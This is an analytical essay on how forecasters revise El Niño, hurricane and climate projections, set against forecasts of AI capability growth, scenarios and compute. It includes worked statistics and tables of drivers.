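In December 2025 the Pacific was still in a La Niña, and the Climate Prediction Center's *Prognostic Discussion for Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (2025) put the chance of neutral conditions in January to March at more than two-thirds. Early in 2026, the *ENSO Forecast* from IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University, gave El Niño a 9% chance for March to May and a 58% chance for May to July. The chance of El Niño stayed between 58% and 61% for every later period through October to December.

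In May, NOAA's *El Niño is likely to emerge soon and continue through winter 2026-27* (2026) put the chance of El Niño at 82% for May to July and 96% for the following winter. The rise from IRI's 58% to NOAA's 82% for May to July isn't strictly a forecast revision, because the two organizations forecast separately.

NOAA's forecasts of El Niño's strength changed quickly after that. In May it gave no single category of strength more than a 37% chance. In June it gave a 63% chance of a very strong El Niño in November to January, meaning a Pacific index at least 2°C above average, according to a copy of its discussion posted in *El Niño Predictions* (bigsurkate, 2026). By 20 August, its Climate Prediction Center put the chance of a very strong event during the autumn and winter above 90%. The center also gave a 69% chance that the index would be at least 2.5°C above average in October to December,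 which would exceed every event since 1950.

IRI had advised caution about its early forecasts because they extended through the "spring predictability barrier". Forecasts made before or during the northern spring have usually been less reliable than those made in summer. The usual explanation is that winds and the ocean influence each other only weakly in spring, so a patch of warm water can fade or grow into an El Niño, depending on a few weeks of wind.

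The barrier affects how much a forecaster should revise an outlook in response to a given signal. Suppose x is the warming a model predicts and r is the correlation between such predictions and what later happened. If x and the outcome are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, the best linear estimate of the outcome is r × x, with a remaining uncertainty of √(1 − r²). If the model predicts 2 standard deviations of warming and r is 0.5, as it might be in spring, the estimate is 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.87. If r is 0.9, as it might be in summer, the same prediction gives an estimate of 1.8 with an uncertainty of 0.44. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the outcome exceeds 1 standard deviation is 50% in the first case and 97% in the second.

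Forecasters know r because they have many past springs and summers to compare. They can also say in advance which observations would justify a large revision. In May, NOAA noted that the ocean and atmosphere had interacted strongly through the summer in the strongest events on record, and that it was not yet clear whether they would do so in 2026.

### The 2026 Atlantic hurricane outlook

Hurricanes draw energy from warm water, but they also need low vertical wind shear, meaning winds that change little with height. El Niño increases wind shear over the Caribbean and the tropical Atlantic, which breaks up developing storms. NOAA issues an outlook for the Atlantic hurricane season each May and updates it in early August, just before the busiest months.

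NOAA classifies seasons by accumulated cyclone energy (ACE), which combines the strength and duration of storms:

ACE = Σv² / 10,000

Here v is a storm's maximum sustained wind speed in knots, taken every six hours while the storm has at least tropical-storm strength. A storm that holds 100-knot winds for a day adds 4 units to the season's total. A season is near normal if its total is between 75.4% and 130% of the 1951–2020 median.

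On 21 May NOAA (2026) expected El Niño to make a below-normal season the most likely result. In its update of 6 August, NOAA (2026) lowered the forecast further. It gave each range in the table a 70% chance of containing the result:

| | 21 May | 6 August | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a below-normal season | 55% | 75% | Below normal |
| Chance of a near-normal season | 35% | 20% | |
| Chance of an above-normal season | 10% | 5% | |
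| Named storms | 8–14 | 7–13 | 10 |
| Hurricanes | 3–6 | 2–6 | 1 |
| Major hurricanes | 1–3 | 0–2 | 1 |
| ACE, as a share of the median | 45–115% | 30–90% | About 20% |

NOAA described each driver in both documents, so readers can see what had changed:

| Driver | 21 May | 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific temperature index | +0.4°C | +1.4°C |
| El Niño in August to October | 81% chance of moderate or stronger | 90% chance of strong or very strong |
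| Predicted warmth of the tropical Atlantic in August to October | +0.42°C | +0.23°C |
| Atlantic trade winds | Weaker than normal (favours storms) | Stronger than normal in places |
| West African monsoon, the source of many storms | Near average, with rain too far north to help storms | Much the same |

All the important changes made fewer storms more likely. By August, NOAA also thought the remaining Atlantic warmth might slightly suppress storms, because the rest of the tropics was unusually warm too.

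The odds of a below-normal season rose from 1.2 to 3, so the news between May and August multiplied them by about 2.5. That factor is modest for such a large change in the Pacific because NOAA had already given El Niño a 98% chance in May. Most of the revision reflected El Niño's greater strength, not its arrival.

The stronger El Niño also led NOAA to change which past years it compared with 2026. In May it used all El Niño years in periods of high hurricane activity, which had produced 3 to 9 hurricanes and 55% to 165% of the median ACE. In August it used only strong and very strong El Niños, which had produced 2 to 4 hurricanes and 33% to 89% of the median. The new ACE forecast matches the second group almost exactly. NOAA is inconsistent about how reliable that group is. It says in one place that every such season since 1950 was below normal, and in another that 1965 was near normal because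 of the long-lived Hurricane Betsy.

NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) quotes the agency's administrator, Neil Jacobs, who credited an accurate El Niño forecast with helping NOAA to "accurately forecast this season". The forecast category was correct, and the numbers of named storms and major hurricanes fell within the forecast ranges, but the number of hurricanes and the total ACE fell below even the lowered August ranges. WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026) reports that no Atlantic season had produced so few hurricanes since 1925. The ACE total was about 20 units, which a single storm with 100-knot winds would produce in five days.

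If NOAA's ranges are well calibrated, an average of 2.8 out of 4 should contain the result, so two misses are unremarkable. They are even less surprising because a season with few hurricanes also tends to have a low ACE. Colorado State University, which issues its own forecasts, also predicted too high an ACE, and its revisions were in the right direction but too small. It predicted 73% of average ACE in April, 57% in June and 41% in July and August, according to WLRN, and the outcome was 16%.

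One possible reason is that even the strongest El Niños on record were a poor guide to this one. In August NOAA had warned that a record-breaking event might have effects that nobody had observed, and WLRN reports record wind shear over large parts of the western tropical Atlantic and the Caribbean. Chance could also explain part of the forecast error, since one or two tropical storms would have counted as hurricanes if they had been slightly stronger.

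In the eastern Pacific, where El Niño encourages hurricanes, the forecasts were more accurate. NOAA's *2026 Eastern and Central Pacific Hurricane Outlook Summary* (2026) predicted 15 to 22 named storms, 9 to 14 hurricanes and 5 to 9 major hurricanes. The season ended with 20, 10 and 8, as Commander (2026) reports in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*.

### When El Niño came too late

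A similar August revision went wrong in 2018. NOAA raised the chance of a below-normal Atlantic season from 25% in May to 60% in August, because the tropical Atlantic was cool and El Niño seemed likely to develop in time to suppress storms. It predicted 9 to 13 named storms and 4 to 7 hurricanes. The season produced 15 named storms and 8 hurricanes, including Florence and Michael. It ended above normal, an outcome NOAA had given a 10% chance. The Atlantic warmed, and NOAA did not declare an El Niño until the following February.

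Something given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so the result alone doesn't prove that the revision was unreasonable. In August 2018 El Niño was only a prediction, whereas in August 2026 it was already present and strengthening. The formula for a wet winter separates these situations, because q is the chance that the driver will change and f describes what follows if it does. If forecasters publish only the combined probability, readers can't tell afterwards whether q or f was wrong.

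In its May 2026 outlook, NOAA named 2002 and 2018 as El Niño years with more storms and catastrophic damage, and warned that a late or weak El Niño could allow a similar season. It also noted that Atlantic temperatures had become slightly more influential relative to Pacific temperatures in recent years. If so, a forecaster who relied on older seasons would overestimate El Niño's effect, even with a perfect forecast of its strength. The 2026 season did not confirm that concern.

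Early results can also mislead. The 2025 Atlantic season had a marked lull in the middle but still finished above normal (Colorado State University, *CSU researchers successfully predict above-normal 2025 Atlantic hurricane season*, 2025). The university's July and August forecasts, based on the state of the ocean and atmosphere, were close to the outcome. Anyone who had extrapolated from the lull would have revised in the wrong direction.

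### Measuring against a drifting baseline

"Normal" currently means the average for 1991 to 2020. By international convention, weather services use the three most recent complete decades, and the Climate Prediction Center adopted this period in May 2021. Because the climate is warming, the average is colder than the current climate. The middle of the period is about 20.5 years before 2026, so if a season warms by 0.03°C a year, the average is about 0.6°C too cold. The gap will widen until weather services adopt the next period.

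To bring its forecasts up to date, the Center uses "optimal climate normals", which are averages of the most recent years. Older instructions specify 10 years for temperature and 15 for rainfall, while the National Weather Service now gives 15 years. As with a window of AI scores, a shorter average is more current but noisier. Suppose that temperatures vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 1°C. For a forecast of 2026, the errors would be as follows:

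| Average used | Error from being out of date | Error from noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2020 | 0.62°C | 0.18°C | 0.64°C |
| Last 15 years | 0.24°C | 0.26°C | 0.35°C |
| Last 10 years | 0.17°C | 0.32°C | 0.36°C |
| Last 5 years | 0.09°C | 0.45°C | 0.46°C |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Under these assumptions, periods of 10 and 15 years do about equally well, and both do better than much longer or shorter ones. The choice of baseline also affects how skilful a forecaster appears, because in a warming climate a forecaster can often be right just by calling every season "above normal".

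Warming also distorted the measurement of El Niño itself. The traditional index compares the temperature of one region of the Pacific with that region's 30-year average. If all the tropical oceans warm, the index rises even when there is no El Niño. On 1 February 2026 NOAA therefore adopted a relative index:

relative index = k × (Pacific anomaly − average anomaly of the whole tropics)

An anomaly is a departure from the 30-year average. The factor k rescales the result so that it varies as much as the old index. If the Pacific region is 1.5°C warmer than its average and the tropics as a whole are 0.5°C warmer than theirs, the relative anomaly is 1.0°C before rescaling.

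*Implementing a Relative Oceanic Niño Index effective February 1, 2026* (Timofeyeva, 2026) gives two reasons for adopting the index. The relative index depends less on the choice of reference period, which makes events many decades apart easier to compare. It also corresponds more closely to changes in tropical rainfall, which heats the atmosphere and so alters the weather elsewhere. Michelle L'Heureux, who leads NOAA's El Niño team, told PreventionWeb that the traditional index was "increasingly misaligned" with these changes in the atmosphere.

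NOAA recalculated the whole record with the new index. According to the National Weather Service's *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026), three weak El Niño winters, including 2014–15 and 2019–20, no longer count as El Niños, while 1992–93 now does. The winter of 2024–25 now counts as a La Niña. The peak of the 2023–24 El Niño fell from 2.1°C to 1.5°C, although its effects on the weather were the same.

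Such changes can also alter the historical frequencies behind an outlook. The 2023 Atlantic hurricane season was above normal even though an El Niño was developing. On the old index, that El Niño became very strong, which would make 2023 an exception to the rule that strong El Niños bring quiet seasons. On the new index, its peak barely reached the 1.5°C threshold for a strong event. The stricter classification may well be physically better, but part of the rule's apparent reliability now depends on it. NOAA still updates the old index, so anyone can check how much a conclusion depends on the choice of index.

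### What AI forecasters can borrow

AI forecasters could easily adopt a fixed schedule for updates. Prompt revisions such as the AI Futures Project's in November are useful, but if forecasters publish only after striking news, readers never learn about the months when the evidence justified no change. They can combine scheduled and prompt updates, as weather forecasters do. Once a season has begun, the Climate Prediction Center directs users to observations and shorter-range forecasts, while still issuing its seasonal outlooks on schedule.

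AI forecasters could also publish a table of drivers like the one above for hurricanes, listing old and new estimates of compute growth, algorithmic progress and AI's contribution to research. With such a table in August 2026, readers would have seen easily that the AI Futures Project had left its compute projections unchanged since December. An archive of the original forecasts would settle discrepancies such as the one between the AI Futures Project's two versions of its December medians. The Climate Prediction Center's website has sections for past forecasts, their verification and seasonal post-mortems, as its *Canonical Correlation Analysis (CCA) Tool* page shows.

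After a change like METR's new task suite, organisations that measure AI could keep the old series going for a while, as NOAA does. This takes more work in AI than in climate science, because someone has to run new models on the old tasks, whereas both climate indices can be calculated from the same temperature readings. The old series also stops being useful once its tasks are too easy.

Hindcasts of AI capabilities are already possible, and Epoch AI used them to compare eight curves. Correcting a method's bias is harder because it requires many independent cases. If a method's errors have a typical size s, the average error over n independent hindcasts is uncertain by about s/√n. The Climate Prediction Center's description of its model cites 24 years of hindcasts, which would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.2s. The ECI scores that Epoch AI used to look for a break cover four years, so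 they allow at most four separate one-year hindcasts, which would leave an uncertainty of about 0.5s or more. The method's designers also know how those four years turned out and may have chosen its form to fit them.

Seasonal outlooks rest on decades of repeated cases, for which AI forecasters have no substitute. El Niño recurs, so most new events fall within the range of earlier ones, and forecasters can learn its usual effects and the times of year when evidence about it is weak. But training compute reaches new levels every year, and reasoning models have appeared only once. AI forecasters are therefore regularly in the position NOAA reached in August 2026, when El Niño was heading beyond anything in the record.

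AI forecasters also lack equations as well established as those for the movement of air and water. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, tested the central assumption behind their equations on only two families of models. Unlike a hurricane outlook, an AI forecast can also fail because people acted on it. A government or developer that believes an alarming forecast may slow the growth of compute. Climate scientists have the same difficulty with emissions, so they publish a separate projection for each path that emissions might take.

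## How climate projections are revised

A climate projection combines a scenario for drivers such as greenhouse gas emissions with an estimate of how the climate would respond. Climate scientists keep the two separate so that they can revise one without changing the other.

Each path comes from a scenario, a plausible description of the future that follows from a consistent set of assumptions about population, technology and policy. Modellers work out what the scenario implies for emissions, then how much greenhouse gas builds up in the air. The gas changes the forcing, which is the change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. Scientists measure forcing in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide (CO₂), a common approximation is

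forcing = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

Here C is the concentration and C₀ is its level before industrialisation, about 280 parts per million. Each doubling adds about 3.7 watts per square metre.

Climate sensitivity, S, is the warming that a doubling of CO₂ would eventually cause, once the oceans had caught up:

eventual warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

At 420 parts per million, the logarithm is 0.585, so CO₂ at that level would eventually cause 1.8°C of warming if S is 3°C and 2.3°C if S is 4°C. A new estimate of S changes the projection for every scenario, whereas a new emissions path changes C in only one. Sensitivity corresponds to g, the response of the time horizon to effective compute.

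### Three sources of uncertainty

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, compared temperature projections from 15 climate models under three emissions scenarios. They divided the spread into natural variability, disagreement among models given the same forcing, and differences between scenarios:

total variance = V + M(t) + P(t)

Natural variability stays about the same size however far ahead a climate projection goes, while model uncertainty and uncertainty about the path of emissions grow.

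In projections of average regional temperature for the first decade, natural variability accounts for 40% to 60% of the uncertainty in most places. By the fourth decade, disagreement among models is the largest source of uncertainty almost everywhere. By the ninth, the choice of emissions scenario is the largest source over much of the globe, although model disagreement still dominates near the poles. The scenarios separate slowly because the climate responds to emissions with a delay. Projections that started in 2000 were nearly identical across scenarios until about 2025.

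The total uncertainty in projected global average temperature is smallest, relative to the expected warming, about 40 years ahead. Before then, the warming is small compared with the uncertainty, and later, large differences between the scenarios add to the uncertainty.

P depends heavily on which scenarios the analyst includes. A plain variance across three scenarios implicitly gives each a probability of one third. Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge that their method is simple and that better estimates would change the numbers, but they expect the pattern for the next few decades to hold.

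The same division works for an AI forecast. Suppose the ECI is rising by 14 points a year, new records scatter around the trend by 1.2 points, and the forecaster's estimate of the pace has a standard error of 1.5 points a year. Suppose also that compute growth may slow a year from now, which would cut the pace to 9.8 points a year, and that the forecaster gives the two compute paths equal weight. The shares of the variance are then:

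| Time ahead | Scatter | Uncertain pace | Compute path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 1 year | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| 3 years | 4% | 51% | 45% |
| 5 years | 1% | 44% | 55% |

Sources of uncertainty become important in the same order as in climate projections, but over years instead of decades. Forecasters can ignore the compute path when predicting next spring's models, but have to treat it as a main source of uncertainty when predicting those of 2031.

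### When emissions leave the old path

The best-known dispute over a driver's path concerns RCP8.5, a 2011 scenario named for its forcing in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. It assumed a large population, slow technological progress and a great expansion in coal use. Many studies called it "business as usual", implying that the world would follow it unless governments adopted new policies.

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 required an implausible amount of coal. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters added that cheaper renewable energy and existing climate policies had made such high emissions increasingly unlikely. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 the same year. They found that its cumulative CO₂ emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the actual total, and that it best matched the emissions projected through mid-century under current and stated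 policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that this match depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below those in the scenario.

The defence is stronger for the middle of the century than for 2100. Emissions scenarios differ little in their first 15 years, so a close match up to 2020 is weak evidence about the following 80 years. A scenario with strong forcing is still useful because it makes the effects of warming easier to distinguish from natural variability, and because it covers the possibility that warming soils and oceans will absorb less CO₂ than expected.

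The designers of the next set of scenarios sided with the critics about 2100. Their scenarios are for CMIP7, the latest round of a project in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judge the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, to be implausible. They give the same reasons as Hausfather and Peters, along with recent emissions trends. They also found that many of the old low-emissions paths no longer fit what has happened since 2020, so the new range is narrower at both ends:

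| Scenario | Assumption |
|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy, and emissions are as high as is plausible |
| High-to-Low | Like High until the second half of the century, then rapid cuts to net-zero CO₂ in 2100 |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then a gradual decline to net-zero CO₂ in 2100 |
| Low | Warming probably stays below 2°C |
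| Very Low | Rapid cuts, with warming exceeding 1.5°C by as little as is plausible and returning to it by 2100 |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts and more warming at the peak, then net removal of greenhouse gases to return to 1.5°C by 2100 |

Van Vuuren and colleagues expect warming in 2100 to range from about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C across these scenarios. A lower emissions path doesn't rule out greater warming, because the climate's response to emissions is still uncertain. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the IAMC, a consortium of scenario modellers, notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

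The new judgement doesn't show that RCP8.5 was unreasonable in 2011, when global emissions had been growing by about 3% a year for a decade. Much of the research that used it remains useful. For example, a study of how crops fare in a world 3°C warmer depends much more on the amount of warming than on the year it happens. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, therefore gave many results by level of warming as well as by date.

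Revising scenarios is slow. For the previous set, the work from emissions data to the final climate model runs lasted from 2015 to 2020, and by then five of the projected years had passed. For CMIP7, the designers matched emissions to the historical record up to 2023 and planned the first full model runs for spring 2026.

CMIP7 also changes which quantities drive the models. In earlier rounds, most models took the concentration of CO₂ as given. Now most runs will start from emissions, and each model will calculate how much of the CO₂ stays in the air. This may widen the spread of projections even if scientists are no less certain about anything than before. Modelling centres will run the Medium scenario both ways to show how much of the spread comes from this change.

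AI forecasters face a similar choice over algorithmic efficiency. Those who project it separately from compute treat it as a driver. Whitfill and colleagues model it as dependent on experimental compute, which makes it part of the response. Readers can't compare the two kinds of forecast until they know what each one counts as a driver and what it counts as part of the response.

### Revising the response

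By 2021 the IPCC had to deal with climate models that warmed too much. Climate sensitivity in the CMIP6 models ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C, while other evidence, including past climates and direct study of clouds, put it very likely between 2°C and 5°C. Several of the most sensitive models also simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded. A plain average of all the models would therefore have overstated future warming.

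The IPCC therefore used observed warming to constrain the models' projections. One of the methods it drew on gives each model a weight that falls as its error about the past grows. A simplified version is

weight = e^(−(d/σ)²)

Here d is the gap between simulated and observed past warming, and σ sets how quickly a model's weight falls as that gap grows. Suppose three models miss past warming by 0.1°C, 0°C and 0.3°C, and project 2.5°C, 3.0°C and 4.5°C of future warming. With σ at 0.2°C, their weights are 0.78, 1 and 0.11. The plain average of the projections is 3.3°C, and the weighted average is 2.9°C. The full method also reduces the weight of models that share much of their code, because their projections are not independent evidence.

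The IPCC combined the results of three such studies with a simple model based on its own assessment of climate sensitivity. This corrected the estimated response to emissions in every scenario without changing the emissions themselves.

A climate model can match past warming and still have the wrong sensitivity. Particles from burning coal and oil cool the climate, so a model that overestimates both this cooling and the warming from CO₂ can reproduce the past because the two errors cancel. Warming since about 1980 is a better test because the global cooling effect of particles changed less over that period. An AI forecaster can make the same mistake by overestimating the response to compute and underestimating the contribution of better data. The forecast will fit the record as long as compute and data quality keep increasing at their usual rates.

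### Yearly updates

The IPCC publishes a full assessment only every six to eight years. Since 2023, a group of scientists led by Piers Forster has updated the main indicators every year, using methods close to the IPCC's. Their 2025 edition put the average temperature in 2024 at 1.52°C above the late-nineteenth-century level but attributed only 1.36°C to human activity. Most of the difference came from natural variability, including an El Niño, so one record year changed the estimate of the long-term trend very little. The human contribution had risen by about 0.27°C over a decade.

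The group also updates the remaining carbon budget, which is how much more CO₂ people can emit while keeping an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The IPCC had put it at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. The 2025 edition put it at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025. Five years of emissions, at about 40 billion tonnes a year, account for a little over half of the drop. The rest came from new data and revised methods, including a higher estimate of how much warming had already happened. Attributing the whole drop to emissions would make the world's emission rate look almost twice as high as it was.

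### Running a new path through an emulator

A full climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and takes weeks or months on a supercomputer to simulate a century, so modelling centres can run only a few scenarios. For other scenarios, scientists use an emulator, a much simpler model adjusted to reproduce the full models' results.

The simplest emulator is a single multiplication. In full models, warming rises almost in proportion to the total CO₂ ever emitted, and the IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. If emissions stay at 40 billion tonnes a year for 50 years, the total is 2,000 billion tonnes and the additional warming is 0.9°C. If they fall steadily to zero over the same period, the total and the warming both halve. If they stay flat for ten years and then fall steadily to zero over 40, the total is 1,200 billion tonnes and the warming is 0.54°C.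 To revise the response, a scientist replaces 0.45 with a new estimate and repeats the multiplication.

This shortcut leaves out other gases and particles. The emulator FaIR includes them and calculates concentrations, then forcing, then temperature. Scientists run it many times with different parameter values consistent with the evidence, which gives a range of warming for each path. Van Vuuren and colleagues used FaIR to estimate temperatures for the CMIP7 scenarios before any full model had run them.

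Emulators are least reliable in scenarios far from those used to calibrate them. Van Vuuren and colleagues single out scenarios where temperature peaks and then declines, because few have been run with full models. They also note that emulators still have difficulty with daily weather and with several variables at once, so they ask modelling centres to run all seven scenarios with full models.

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for the time horizon works much like an emulator, but it has no detailed model of AI progress to imitate.

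### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Suppose a port is deciding whether to spend an extra $60 million on a higher sea wall. The extra height would prevent $400 million of damage under the High scenario and none under the others, so it is worth building if the chance of the High scenario is more than 60/400, or 15%. If the scenarios come without probabilities, the port can calculate this threshold but can't tell from them whether the chance of the High scenario exceeds it.

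The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that if experts didn't supply probabilities, users, who know less, would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on human choices, which don't have probabilities in the way natural processes do.

Another objection to a single forecast is that governments use the projections to decide how much to emit. Suppose a forecaster expects governments to cut emissions sharply and so predicts 2°C of warming. A government that reads the forecast may conclude that the problem is under control and do less. It needs to know how much warming would follow if it acted and how much if it didn't, and a forecast that averages over the government's possible decisions gives neither figure.

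Several research groups have published probabilistic emissions projections. Van Vuuren and colleagues find them useful but decline to assign probabilities themselves, because the methods involve subjective judgements that many researchers don't share. They leave the question to later research.

The scenarios still contain rough judgements about probability. The designers call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is non-negligible, and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. They also warn against treating the Medium scenario as the most likely one. It matters who makes these judgements. Pielke Jr. points out in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that 16 of the 29 creators of the scenario dataset are affiliated with one of two research institutes, in Austria and Germany. The designers did consult an advisory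 group of about 80 people and open their proposal to public review, which reduces the risk of shared blind spots but doesn't remove it.

The two sides have different readers in mind. A port can't influence global emissions, so even a rough probability for each emissions path is useful to it. A parliament voting on a climate law needs separate projections for each choice. Experts could publish both, as long as they kept the probabilities separate from the projections.

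### AI forecasts with conditions attached

The AI Futures Project made a similar choice in August 2026, when it began to condition its forecasts on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns. The forecasters now think that forecasting the fastest path is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

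Governments and international bodies have mostly published sets of scenarios instead. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, wrote four for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They interviewed nine experts and assigned no probabilities, because they found the evidence too weak to rule any of the four out. To make the scenarios concrete, they extrapolated time horizons in several fields. The last column of this table shows what their assumptions imply for software, starting from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025 and a first doubling time of seven months:

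| Scenario | Assumption about the horizon | Horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice its 2025 length | Never |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | Late 2040 |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | Mid-2030 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Early 2029 |

The "month" here is a calendar month of 730 hours, which is more than four months of full-time work. In the accelerating scenario, the doubling times add up to 7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 70 months, so the horizon would become infinite in mid-2031. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary and do not extrapolate beyond one month, where they think the measure stops being useful.

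These paths went out of date quickly. The analysis used information up to October 2025, when GPT-5's 80% horizon on software tasks was 26 minutes. On the accelerating path, that horizon would have reached about an hour by May 2026, but METR reported more than three hours that month for an early version of Claude Mythos. Part of the gap comes from METR's new task suite. The scenarios also cover abilities such as social interaction and robotics, so a fast result in software doesn't show that the whole accelerating scenario is coming true. Still, AI scenarios probably need revising at least once a year, whereas climate scientists can use theirs for most of a decade.

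The OECD scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues also differ from climate scenarios by starting from a fixed outcome. Climate scientists name a scenario after its emissions and then calculate a range of temperatures. In the OECD account, progress might slow because investment falls, governments restrict development, or larger models stop bringing the usual gains. Readers therefore can't use news about chip supply to revise the scenario, and a government can't use the scenario to find out what a new law would do. In the equation from Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon as much as halving the response to compute. More investment could reverse the first slowdown, but in the second case it would have only half its usual effect.

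The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise treats a slowdown, steady progress and acceleration as plausible before 2030. The OECD scenarios contributed to it, according to a note in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or accelerated. It treats security, adoption and international cooperation as separate uncertainties, so readers can at least consider how the same technology would turn out under different policies.

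### What a forecast without pauses leaves out

A forecast that assumes nobody slows AI development gives the probability of a milestone only under that assumption. Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 is one such forecast. If a reader thinks a serious slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would cut the figure to 20%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. A school system or an insurer needs the overall probability, but the forecast supplies only the 60%, not the chance of a slowdown or its effect.

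Slowdowns are also more likely if AI progresses quickly, because rapid progress alarms people. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and governments would intervene in 60% of the fast cases but only 10% of the slow ones. Only 31% of the cases without intervention would then be fast (0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.31). If governments couldn't intervene, half of all cases would be fast. A forecast of what happens "if nobody slows AI development" could therefore describe either the worlds where nobody wants to slow it or a world where nobody can. The AI Futures Project's wording, "as fast as is technically feasible", suggests the second.

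The condition is also hard to check. Companies always face some regulation, local opposition to data centres and caution among their own staff, so development never goes quite as fast as it could. If the milestone arrives late, the forecaster can say that the condition didn't hold, and readers can't easily tell whether that is a fair explanation or an excuse.

A forecast of the fastest path is a useful starting point for a government deciding whether to impose a pause, just as the High scenario is for climate policy. It would be less useful if it already included a guess about what the government would do. But climate scientists publish the High scenario alongside six others, and the difference between two paths shows the effect of a policy. The AI Futures Project could do the same. Since August, its model has explicitly simulated the training run of the leading AI system, so the forecasters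 can estimate how much a cut in the compute available for AI development would delay each milestone.

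## How far capability moves when a driver moves

The effect of a compute cut on a milestone depends on how strongly and how soon capability responds to compute. A forecaster who wants to revise a forecast before new scores arrive has to estimate both.

If compute growth halves, the ECI's growth might immediately fall from 14 points a year to 9.8. As with other changes of slope, the scores would take about a year to show this clearly. A forecaster who revises at once, and thinks the effect is equally likely to be 4.2 points a year or nothing, would minimize expected squared error by lowering the forecast pace by 2.1 points a year. Later scores would show whether to complete the revision or reverse it.

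### Compute

Whitfill and colleagues' estimate implies that multiplying training compute by ten, with algorithms held fixed, makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long (10^0.454). On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the gain from the same increase matches about ten months of progress at the frontier, judging by LLaMA 2, or about six months, judging by LLaMA 3.1.

More compute also allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues include this effect, tenfold more research compute eventually makes the horizon 7.8 (10^0.89) times as long. The smaller estimate, without this effect, suits a forecast of the next model, while the larger one suits a forecast of what happens if the change in compute lasts for years.

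Compute itself takes time to change. Epoch AI estimated how long developers have to wait for it at different levels of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
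| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI argues that investors will want to see the returns from one round of spending before they pay for a much larger one, so longer waits will slow the growth of compute. At the time, OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute, and its value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the trillion-dollar mark until around 2035.

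The size of this effect is uncertain. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money to build. Epoch AI's numbers are not quite consistent, since it also describes the added wait as eight months and says that four months is plausible. Training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two after total compute slows, because developers can give training a larger share of their compute.

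The leading companies' spending showed no slowdown by November 2026, when Epoch AI reported that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This growth is weak evidence against the argument about waiting times, because spending partly reflects commitments that companies made years ago. A single company can also outgrow the industry for a while. The capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. If both rates held, a company that started with a tenth of that capacity and grew fourfold a year would need all of it in just over five years.

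The 2.6-fold figure is growth in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI also estimated growth in the same chips' capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and on communication between chips. That capacity grew 4.6-fold, which is 60% faster on a logarithmic scale. Reinforcement learning and AI-assisted research both require models to generate huge amounts of text, so the 4.6-fold figure may be the better input for them. A forecaster who uses the lower figure for everything could mistake ordinary hardware progress for a stronger response of capability to compute.

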